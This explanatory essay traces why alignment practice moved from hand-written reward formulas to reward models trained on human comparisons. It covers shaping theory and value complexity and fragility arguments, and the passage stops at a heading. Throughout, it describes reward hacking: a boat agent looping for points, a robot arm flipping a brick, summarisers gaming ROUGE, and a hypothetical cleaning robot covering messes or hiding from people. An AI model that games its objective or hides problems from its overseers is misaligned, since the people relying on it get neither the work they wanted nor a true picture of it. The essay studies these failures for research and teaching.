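# Why AI alignment moved from hand-coded rewards to learning from human preferences

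## What changed, and what would count as a cause

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their designers or users want. For systems that learn by trial and error, part of that work is supplying the score that the system learns to raise. Until about 2017, the people training such systems usually wrote the scoring rule themselves, as a formula or a short program, or borrowed an existing one, such as the points in a video game. By the end of 2022, the best-known AI assistant was ChatGPT. To train it, OpenAI had collected people's judgments about which answers were better, fitted a neural network to those judgments, and used the network's predictions as the score instead of a hand-written rule.

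A simulated robot shows the two methods side by side. Hopper has one leg and exists only in a physics simulator; The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) likened it to a bendy lamp post. Researchers wanted it to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the rule they wrote by hand, a few lines of Python that come to this:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{power} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

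Backroll is how fast the robot rotates backwards, height is how high its body is, and backslide is how fast it moves backwards along the floor. Power multiplies each motor command by the speed of the joint it drives. No term represents a full turn or a landing. The researchers spent two hours on this rule, and it worked.

In the other method, a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip, so nobody had to write a formula. About 900 choices were enough, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and OpenAI judged the resulting flip much more elegant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the demonstration, reports that its authors did the judging themselves. Because of that, and because this was one trick by one robot, the comparison of two hours with one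 may not hold for other tasks. The difference in the knowledge each method requires does generalize. A person needs some idea of how rotation, height and joint speed combine into a flip to write the formula, but only needs to recognize a backflip to pick a clip.

### The terms

The *agent* is whatever acts: here, the program that sends commands to Hopper's motors. Its *policy* is the rule it acts by, which takes in what the agent observes (joint angles, speeds, height) and gives a probability for each action it could take. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for what it does. *Reinforcement learning* is trial and error on those numbers. The agent acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the expected total goes up. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

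$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's intention enters through $r$. If $r$ is slightly off, a better algorithm just gets better at the wrong thing.

A *hand-coded reward* is an $r$ that a person writes as a formula or program, like the backflip rule above. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to predict which behaviour people prefer, and its output serves as $r$. *Preference learning* is any method of inferring a goal from people's comparisons.

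A language model can take Hopper's place in this example if the task is to explain how to do a backflip. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage alone, it continues text rather than answering questions, so it may well follow a question about backflips with three more, as if continuing a forum thread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a real example in which the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

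*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest fix. People write good explanations of backflips and many other things, and the model learns to imitate them, without any reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adds a reward. People compare answers that the model has produced, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Instruction tuning* here means any further training that makes a language model follow requests, so it covers both methods, although Lambert and many engineers use the term only for the supervised step.

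The training loop for language models differs from the one for robots. Hopper starts from a random policy and earns a reward at every step. Lambert explains that a language model starts from pretraining and usually gets one score for its whole answer, which has no effect on which question comes next. Engineers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it began, because a reward model is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants. A model that trains hard enough on a proxy can start *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Learning the reward from people does not remove this problem. DeepMind (2017), Google's AI laboratory and OpenAI's partner in the backflip work, reported reward hacking in the same system when human feedback stopped too early in training.

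### The dates

- December 2016: OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that circles a lagoon for points and never finishes the race.
- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues train simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons.
- September 2019: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, apply the method to the language model GPT-2.
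- 2020: Stiennon and others concentrate it on summarising text, a step that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, place between the first language experiments and the general assistants.
- March 2022: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presents InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows written requests.
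- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which it trained by the same methods as InstructGPT with small differences in data collection.
- 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek popularises the *verifiable reward* with its model R1. A program checks the result, for instance by running a unit test or comparing it with a known answer, and the outcome of the check is the reward.

The list starts after others had already tried the basic approach. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, citing experiments with human ratings going back to 2009, and say their contribution is scale. The idea therefore can't by itself explain why the demonstration came in 2017.

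### Whose practice changed

The phrase "alignment practice shifted" covers two groups of people who had been doing very different things.

Machine-learning engineers wrote rewards by hand for both robots and text. Ziegler and colleagues list earlier text systems trained on BLEU (a formula that scores a translation by its overlap with reference translations), ROUGE (a similar formula for summaries), rules from music theory, and event detectors for stories. Sometimes engineers used an existing score instead of writing a reward. In the boat race, OpenAI used the game's own points, assuming they would reflect the aim of finishing. For these engineers, the shift meant replacing the reward in a training program with a learned one. The rest of the program could stay much as it was because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, once the learned reward is in place, what remains is a traditional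 reinforcement learning problem.

Even in the plain engineering sense, human comparisons did not always replace hand-coded rewards. They did in robotics and games, or at least showed that they could, but general-purpose assistants had no such reward to replace. GPT-3 was pretrained, and the obvious next step was supervised fine-tuning. BLEU and ROUGE scored narrow tasks that had reference texts, but no one had a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. Lambert and colleagues make the related point that the methods came from control theory, where success can be clearly defined, and that engineers then applied them to language, where notions of value are much vaguer.

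The other group is safety theorists, the philosophers and researchers who worried about what goals a far more capable future machine would have. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the work usually cited. Most of these theorists trained no systems, so they had no hand-coded rewards to give up, and when they discussed writing human values into a machine, they often did so to show how badly that would go. What looked to them like useful research changed from arguing about which goal to give a machine to running experiments in which a machine learns a goal from people. Lambert dates this change to around 2018, when researchers began to propose reward models as a way to study alignment, not only as a tool for hard reinforcement learning problems.

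A few people were both theorists and engineers. The 2017 paper, for example, cites Bostrom in its introduction and includes experiments on Atari games. If the theorists' arguments affected what engineers built, it was probably through people like these. An engineer who took up RLHF in 2023 because a competitor's chatbot used it may never have encountered those arguments.

### Four candidate causes

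One philosophical explanation is that people stopped writing rewards by hand because they came to believe that such rewards could not work. On this account, they were persuaded by *value complexity*, the claim that no short formula captures what people want, and *value fragility*, the claim that strongly optimising a slightly wrong statement of human values loses most of the value.

Another is *tractability*, meaning whether a method can be carried out with the labour, computing power and algorithms of the time. The wish to train systems on human feedback was old, but doing so came to require less labour. Christiano and colleagues describe using human feedback directly as the reward as "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their own method needed far less feedback, though The Register noted at the time that harder tasks, such as cooking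 a meal, would take more and might cost a lot.

The growth of language models is a third candidate. Larger models can do more things that are worth steering and hard to score by formula, and they also make better reward models. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on top of GPT-2 because scoring text requires an understanding of language. The last candidate is commercial pressure. Companies wanted assistants that the public would use, and RLHF helped produce them.

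Philosophical and commercial explanations, for example, may answer different questions, so a full account can include both without contradiction. Wanting a robot to do a backflip without having to write the formula is a *motive*. The fact that an hour of someone's choices is enough to train it is an *enabling condition*. Neither explains why a company with a chatbot to launch would use the same procedure five years later. Explaining that requires a third kind of cause, a *force of spread*.

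Each role leaves different evidence. A motive can exist for decades with no visible result. When an enabling condition arrives, several groups who already had the motive should act on it at about the same time. A force of spread brings in people who never shared the original motive. Value complexity is plausibly a motive, tractability and scale enabling conditions, and commerce a force of spread, but this classification is a guess, because profit can be a motive from the start and a safety argument can help a method spread.

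### Four kinds of evidence

Timing is the easiest test of a cause to apply and the easiest to misuse. A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some explanations. It also has to have changed. If human values were as complex in 1995 as in 2017, their complexity alone cannot explain why the shift happened when it did, though a growing awareness of it might. The order of publication can also mislead. The boat-race post appeared six months before the comparison paper, but it already lists human feedback among the directions that OpenAI was exploring. OpenAI was therefore considering the remedy before the public had heard of the failure, so the publication dates don't show that one led to the other.

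The participants' own statements are more direct evidence of motive, though they vary with the audience. OpenAI introduced the 2017 work as a step towards safe AI, since a slightly wrong goal function can lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind, writing about the same experiments, said the purpose was to let people specify a goal that is not present in the environment, a reason any roboticist could share. The joint paper gives both reasons, and puts applying reinforcement learning to more tasks before the worry about misaligned values. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, but he was writing years later and replying to people who think the work did more harm than good. He is still the best witness to his own reasons, but where his account differs from the 2017 documents, the older documents deserve more weight.

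If one team's motives were decisive, then without that team the method would probably have appeared much later or not at all. Near-simultaneous work by others counts against this. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues, also in 2019, learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations and trained against it, and they list other experiments with human feedback in translation and dialogue. This is decent evidence that language researchers would have developed the method anyway. It is weaker evidence about 2017, because by 2019 the comparison paper had been public for two years and anyone could have built on it.

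The last kind of evidence is what people did when conditions changed. It may be the most telling because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of their reasons. If engineers used human comparisons only because they had no adequate program to score the work, they should drop the comparisons wherever such a program becomes available and keep them elsewhere. If they had instead concluded that any explicit reward is too dangerous to optimise, they should hesitate even when the program exists. Mathematics and coding provide a test, since a program can often check the answer. According to Lambert's account of the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, DeepSeek ran large-scale training on verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and added preference reward models at the final stage for general use.

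## Hand-coded rewards: how they are written and how they fail

Writing a reward by hand is mostly trial and error. An engineer picks quantities that the simulator or sensors can measure and that seem to go with the behaviour she wants. She weights them and combines them into one number, then trains the agent and watches what it does. If the behaviour is wrong, she edits the formula and trains again. This is usually called *reward engineering*, though *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) also applies the term to algorithms that design the reward.

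Human judgment is already part of this loop. The engineer watches a clip, decides that it isn't much of a backflip, and then has to work out which coefficient to change and by how much, which takes at least one more training run and often several. When Booth and colleagues surveyed reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 89% said that the rewards they had designed were suboptimal.

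### The backflip rule, term by term

Hopper's simulator supplies a list of measurements at every step. OpenAI's reward rule, backroll × (1 + 0.3·height + 0.1·power + 0.05·backslide), uses six of them and the three motor commands. OpenAI published the code without explaining the terms, so readers have to infer their purposes from the arithmetic.

The backroll term multiplies all the others, so a robot that stands tall without rotating gets no reward, and one that rotates forwards gets a negative reward. The height term favours turning in the air over rolling on the ground. The power term is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving and negative when they brake, so it presumably encourages a vigorous jump. The backslide term has the smallest weight and slightly favours travelling backwards during the flip.

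Some invented numbers show how the terms trade off against each other at a single moment:

| Moment | Backroll | Height | Power | Backslide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip high in the air | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 × 1.70 = 6.8 |
| Same spin near the floor | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 × 1.40 = 5.6 |
| Faster spin near the floor | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 × 1.40 = 7.0 |

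The fast roll near the floor scores higher than the high flip, which is probably not what anyone wants. Raising the weight on height from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the order, giving the high flip 7.4 and the fast roll 7.25. But the new weight might cause other trouble, such as a robot that jumps high but under-rotates, and the only way to find out is to train again. The old weight was a problem only if Hopper can physically spin that fast so close to the ground, and the formula contains no information about that.

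The rule produces turns even though it has no term for a full turn. Backroll is the speed of backward rotation, so adding it up over time gives the angle turned. Leaving aside the bracket and any discounting, Hopper's total reward is proportional to how far it has rotated backwards. Two turns earn twice as much as one, but one and a half turns ending on the robot's head also earn more than a single turn with a good landing.

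Christiano and colleagues' paper describes the backflip as a behaviour for which it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function", but OpenAI's blog post includes such a function. It took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip than the one learned from human feedback. Hand-coding the backflip was therefore awkward and the result mediocre, but it was not impossible. The people who wrote the function were also promoting the alternative, and a roboticist with more time might have done better.

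### Hints along the way

In Hopper, the agent earns a reward at every step, but many tasks have a natural reward only at the end, such as 100 points for reaching a destination. An agent that starts by acting at random may never get there, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards for progress, an idea borrowed from animal training.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed back.

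*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along a few positions in a row. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. From the far end, the direct route takes three ordinary moves and the final one, for a total of 97. If each ordinary move forward also earns a bonus of 3, the direct route totals 106, but a step forward followed by a step back earns +2 and −1, a net gain of 1. With no discounting, the agent does best by moving back and forth forever.

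The repair is to charge for retreating what the agent earned by advancing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for every situation $s$ that expresses how promising it is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of the original reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

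where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Under standard conditions, any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the reverse.

Adding up the extra rewards along a path shows why. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

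Only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the total bonus. The agent cannot change where it started, so if the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, every route gets the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best route stays the best. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 make a step forward worth +2 and a step back worth −4. Stepping forward and then back therefore loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

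The formal proof works with the value of each action. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Klassen's slides derive

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value in a given situation. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

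Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless.) They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that did not have the potential form.

How much the hints help depends on the potential, and a bad one can leave the agent searching for a very long time. In one of the grid worlds on Klassen's slides, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 therefore estimates how many steps remain, and the negative of that estimate is a sensible potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the agent's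 initial estimates of each action's value, so a good potential gives the agent a head start.

The theorem does not fix a wrong original reward. A correctly shaped version has the same wrong optimum, and the agent may reach it sooner.

### When the agent exploits what was written

The best-known failure comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon with three reappearing targets and learned to circle there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

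The boat race resembles the bicycle case from eighteen years earlier, and DeepMind (2020) explains it the same way. On that account, the points were a shaping reward without the potential form, and they changed the best policy from finishing to circling. This is a fair description of what the game's designers presumably intended the targets to do, but it fits the training run less well. According to OpenAI, the game does not directly reward progress around the course, so the agent had no separate reward for racing that a better bonus could have preserved. Someone would have had to write one, for instance by measuring distance along the track, which would have been easy enough. This suggests that the boat race is mainly evidence about unexamined proxies, and only weak evidence that good rewards are out of reach.

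Rewards can fail even when researchers have thought about them. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot arm trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, which is about one brick above the table when the brick is stacked. The arm flipped the red brick upside down, which raised its underside to about the same height. This earned the reward without the harder task of picking the brick up and placing it.

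The measurement here was accurate, and every properly stacked brick does have a raised underside. But other arrangements have one too, and the designer had not thought of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a designer imagines some training scenarios and makes sure the reward works in those. On a new kind of terrain, the same reward may lead to behavior the designer did not intend. The paper therefore proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and act cautiously in situations the evidence doesn't cover. This approach falls between hand-coding a reward and learning one from human preferences, because a person still writes the reward but the agent no longer takes it literally.

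*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, shows that even a carefully designed proxy is generally unsafe to optimise if it ranks policies differently from the true reward. If the agent may choose any policy, including ones that act at random with any probabilities, some change of policy will raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The only exception is when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes it useless for training. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, there are non-trivial pairs of rewards for which no such change exists.

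The result establishes that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. Many imperfect rewards work fine. The result also applies to any proxy, including reward models, so it gives no reason to prefer learned rewards to written ones.

### When nobody can write the formula

Someone could inspect and repair the rewards for the boat and the Lego arm, but for other tasks it is hard to write an adequate reward in the first place. If the job is to clean a table, a reward for having few objects on it is easy to write, but a robot can maximise that reward by sweeping everything onto the floor. A penalty for breakage would save the plates, but the robot might still throw away a letter that somebody left there to post. To prevent that, the formula would have to tell letters from rubbish using camera pixels, and then wanted letters from junk mail. After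 a few such fixes, the engineer is trying to write down most of what a tidy person knows.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists more tasks of this kind, from ordering food and answering emails to software engineering and running a business, and notes that none of them comes with a reward function. These tasks differ from the boat race only in degree. Anyone can write a formula for a good email, such as one that counts spelling mistakes, but it is hard to write one where a better score still means a better email after an algorithm has made a million attempts to improve the score.

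Language researchers tried anyway. Without a good formula, they most often scored a text by its word overlap with one that a person had written. The simplest version of ROUGE, for example, gives the share of the reference summary's words that also occur in the machine's summary. If the reference is "The council closed the bridge after an inspection found cracks", the accurate summary "Inspectors found cracks, so the city shut the bridge" matches five of the ten words and scores 0.5, while the false summary "The council opened the bridge after an inspection found cracks" matches nine and scores 0.9.

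This is tolerable as a rough check on an ordinary summariser, because a system that is not trained to raise the score will rarely produce near-copies with one crucial word changed. Using it as a reward is riskier. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summariser on news articles with a form of ROUGE as the reward. The version trained on that reward alone had the best overlap score of the versions they compared on their main dataset, but human readers rated it the least readable. They also combined the reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries, and readers preferred the result to either method alone. Later work by others compared an overlap reward directly with a learned one.

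Conversation is harder still, since a remark can have many good replies and a single reference reply is little help in judging the others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues turned some properties of good conversation into a reward and had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. One rule penalised remarks likely to draw a dull answer, defined by a hand-made list of eight phrases such as "I have no idea". Another penalised a speaker for repeating itself from turn to turn, and the third rewarded replies that fitted what came before. They weighted the three rules 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively.

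This reward was built like the one for the backflip, from measurable features with a weight on each. The conversations did get longer and less repetitive, but in some of the sample dialogues the chatbot wandered off the subject. A chatbot can also avoid all eight dull phrases and still say nothing useful. Li and his co-authors acknowledged that no manually defined reward could cover what makes a conversation ideal, and that the system would ideally get its rewards from people. They wrote this a year before the comparison experiments. They were language engineers who came to want human feedback because their own formulas had not produced a good enough chatbot, not because of a theory about human values.

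### Where the score is the goal

Hand-coded rewards also produced some of the most celebrated results in AI in the years just before the shift. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In Go, the reward matches the goal exactly, so a winning strategy is a success however strange it looks.

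Atari games come close to this. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used one algorithm to train agents on 49 games, with changes in the game score as the reward. The agents reached roughly the level of a professional games tester on many of them. Even there, the engineers adjusted the reward, setting every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 so that one set of training parameters would suit all the games. As a result, an agent received the same reward for a small gain as for a large one.

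A written reward is safe when a player who cares only about the score is still playing the game properly. This is true of Go by definition, but not of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game with reappearing targets, so using a game's score as the reward does not by itself make it safe. Engineers today rely on the same condition when they train a model on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

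This record has a selection effect because the field measured its progress on tasks for which somebody had already written the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* explains that researchers like games because a score makes progress easy to measure and so shows which algorithms work best. An engineer could spend a career on such tasks and meet the reward problem only as an occasional nuisance to patch while improving the algorithm. The bicycle paper had described a reward going wrong as early as 1998, but the response was a theorem about writing better bonuses, and researchers evidently kept writing rewards by hand even though they knew these could fail.

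### From a nuisance to a research problem

Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the general problem in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014). His principle is that as learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the wanted behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. It matters more because a capable agent can do more damage with a bad goal, and it is harder because an agent with more options has more ways to collect the reward, all of which the designer has to anticipate. Early AI researchers could mostly ignore this problem and concentrate on achieving whatever goal they were given, but Dewey expected that to change.

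Dewey was writing largely for other theorists. His paper appeared at the AAAI symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, and few engineers training robots would have come across it. Christiano did, and he used Dewey's name for the problem in his own writing.

Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper from inside the machine-learning laboratories, reached a different audience. It dealt with *accidents*, in which a system built for a particular task does something harmful that its designer did not expect. It sorted accidents by where the process had gone wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, or may have a good way of judging behaviour that takes too many resources to use often, or the objective may be fine but the learning itself may go wrong.

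"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its vision, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they can't report new ones. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A penalty for knocking over vases is easy to add, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. The designer means something closer to "do this task, subject to common sense".

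The obvious engineering response is a single penalty that covers all side effects, and the paper works through several candidates. They go wrong in interesting ways:

- A penalty on the difference between the world now and the world at the start gives the robot a reason to stop *anyone* from changing anything, and to resist natural changes too.
- Comparing the world with how it would look had the robot done nothing avoids that, but "doing nothing" is a poor baseline for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.
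- *Empowerment*, an existing measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, could serve as a penalty on influence. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Penalising empowerment might even lead the robot to smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues did not give up on finding a general penalty. They proposed refinements and experiments, including learning the penalty from many tasks instead of defining it. Still, each candidate penalty has the same problem as a hand-coded reward. It is a measurable stand-in for "don't cause trouble", and an agent can score well on it while still causing trouble.

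*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising a system when human judgment is impractical to use often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Its owners can check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but they can't ask about every object. On this framing, designers need a practical way to use human judgment rather than a better reward formula.

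The paper deliberately focused on problems that were ready for experiments on current systems. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme cases such as superintelligent agents with misspecified goals, but the paper held that accidents could be discussed productively without them. An engineer could accept everything in it without holding any view about the far future. Two of its six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also co-wrote the 2017 comparison paper, and Amodei co-wrote the boat-race post between the two papers.

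## Value complexity and value fragility: what each says about hand-coding

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made its case without assuming superintelligent machines. Nearly ten years earlier, safety theorists who did assume such machines had argued against writing goals by hand. Most of their argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set it out in blog posts between 2007 and 2009. It rests on two claims, value complexity and value fragility, which readers often confuse, though only one of them gives a reason to prefer learned rewards to written ones.

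### A wish about a burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has 3D scanners and can match a photograph, so the user identifies the mother by her photo and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

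Like a hand-coded reward, the distance rule measures something that goes along with a rescue in the cases its author had in mind. The user can patch it to rule out futures that scatter the building over a large area, but then the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump's general safeguard, a Regret Button, also fails. The pump steers hard away from any future in which the user presses the button, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

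Each patch records one judgment that the user would have made on seeing the result, and Yudkowsky argues that there are far too many of these to record. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned, not traumatised, and not alone on a desert island. The user would accept losing the family dog to save her, but not a bystander, and these judgments might change if she had only eighteen months to live anyway. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

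### Two separate claims

*Complexity of value* (2016), an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited, defines value complexity precisely, using *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. For example, the letters "ab" repeated a million times make a long text with low complexity, because a very short program can print it. Value complexity is the claim that if an AI can't take in any more information from people once it is finished, its goal must contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptably good things.

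According to the entry, human values consist of many independent facts that no simple principle generates. It illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Pursuing happiness alone would not protect the other values. A machine with a little influence might make people happier by giving them more freedom, but a machine that could do anything would get more happiness from a huge number of brains set to maximum pleasure, with no freedom at all.

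Value fragility concerns goals that are nearly right. Yudkowsky supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of those bytes might achieve 0% of the value, not the 95% one would naively expect, because the missing bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. In his *Value is Fragile* (2009), a mind with every human value except boredom might replay one highly optimised experience forever. A mind that valued feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. He grants that not every omission would be this bad, but in *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would lose most of the future's expected value.

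Neither claim implies the other. A telephone number is simple but fragile, since one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger. A shopping list for a large wedding is complex because it is long and can't be derived from a principle. It is still robust, since forgetting the napkins doesn't affect the other items. In the burning building example, some omissions do limited harm and others ruin the outcome. A wish that leaves out the dog may still save the mother even if the dog dies, but a wish that doesn't specify that the mother be alive is worthless.

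### Writing down the goal, or a way of finding it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names two ways a designer might respond. *Direct specification* means writing the goal itself into the system, either as rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, or as a quantity to maximise. Every hand-coded reward is a direct specification. *Indirect normativity* means giving the system a procedure for finding the goal. The main example is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Its designers would not have to know those wishes in advance.

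A procedure for finding the goal may be much shorter than the goal itself, just as the instructions for taking a census are shorter than the census. Arbital, a reference site with entries on MIRI's research problems, makes this point in a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Value complexity is therefore an objection only to goals that must be complete without further information from people, and not to indirect normativity, which specifies a procedure for finding the goal. The Arbital passage adds that, as of 2017, nobody had offered a formal proposal for such a procedure that survived criticism.

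RLHF falls somewhere between the two. Its designers specify a procedure for collecting comparisons and fitting a network to them. But the comparisons record what some people preferred after a quick look, which may be far from what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. Once the engineers stop collecting comparisons, the reward model is a fixed function, like any formula.

### The argument against hand-coding

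Put together, the theorists' argument runs as follows:

1. Human values are complex.
2. A person can write only a short, partial formula for them.
3. A strong optimiser exploits whatever the formula leaves out.
4. Therefore nobody should hand-code the goal of a strong optimiser.

The evidence that human values are complex is mostly intuition. *Complexity of value* acknowledges that there is no central demonstration and offers a counting argument instead. Most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 would shrink to 990 bytes. (Counting the strings gives a far smaller fraction, about 1 in $2^{80}$.) But the argument is about random strings, and human values came from evolution and culture, so they could have more pattern. The entry also acknowledges that a tiny program might produce human-like values by re-running evolution repeatedly. It sets that case aside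 because the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

As a claim about specifications that someone could actually use, value complexity is hard to doubt for human values as a whole. But most engineers never needed to specify all of human values. OpenAI's researchers wrote a usable reward for a backflip in two hours. Rescuing one person from a fire is also a narrow task, and it involves all of morality in Yudkowsky's story only because the pump can choose among every physically possible way of doing it. So for narrow tasks, the complexity of human values matters only if the optimiser is strong.

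The premise about short formulas is false if taken literally, since programmers write software with millions of lines. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has suggested that a hundred people working for a hundred years might write a description of human values that came pretty close. A better version of the premise is that a formula can use only terms that a program can compute, and "uninjured" and "friendship" are not among them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made this point about instructing a young AI to become friendly once it is clever enough. He wrote that somebody has to code that instruction, and that there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what the programmer meant.

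*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) supports the premise with an argument from economics. Contracts between people are also incomplete, even though lawyers and economists have studied them for decades, so the paper urges AI researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not merely as poor engineering. Incomplete contracts still work tolerably well between people because, the paper argues, people have a sense of what their community regards as wrong and are reluctant to do it. It would be fairly safe to give a short instruction to a machine with the same sense. No machine had it in 2007, when Yudkowsky wrote about the Outcome Pump. Language models now plausibly have some of it, so the premise may have been true of the technology of 2007 but may no longer be true in the same way.

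### What an optimiser does with an omission

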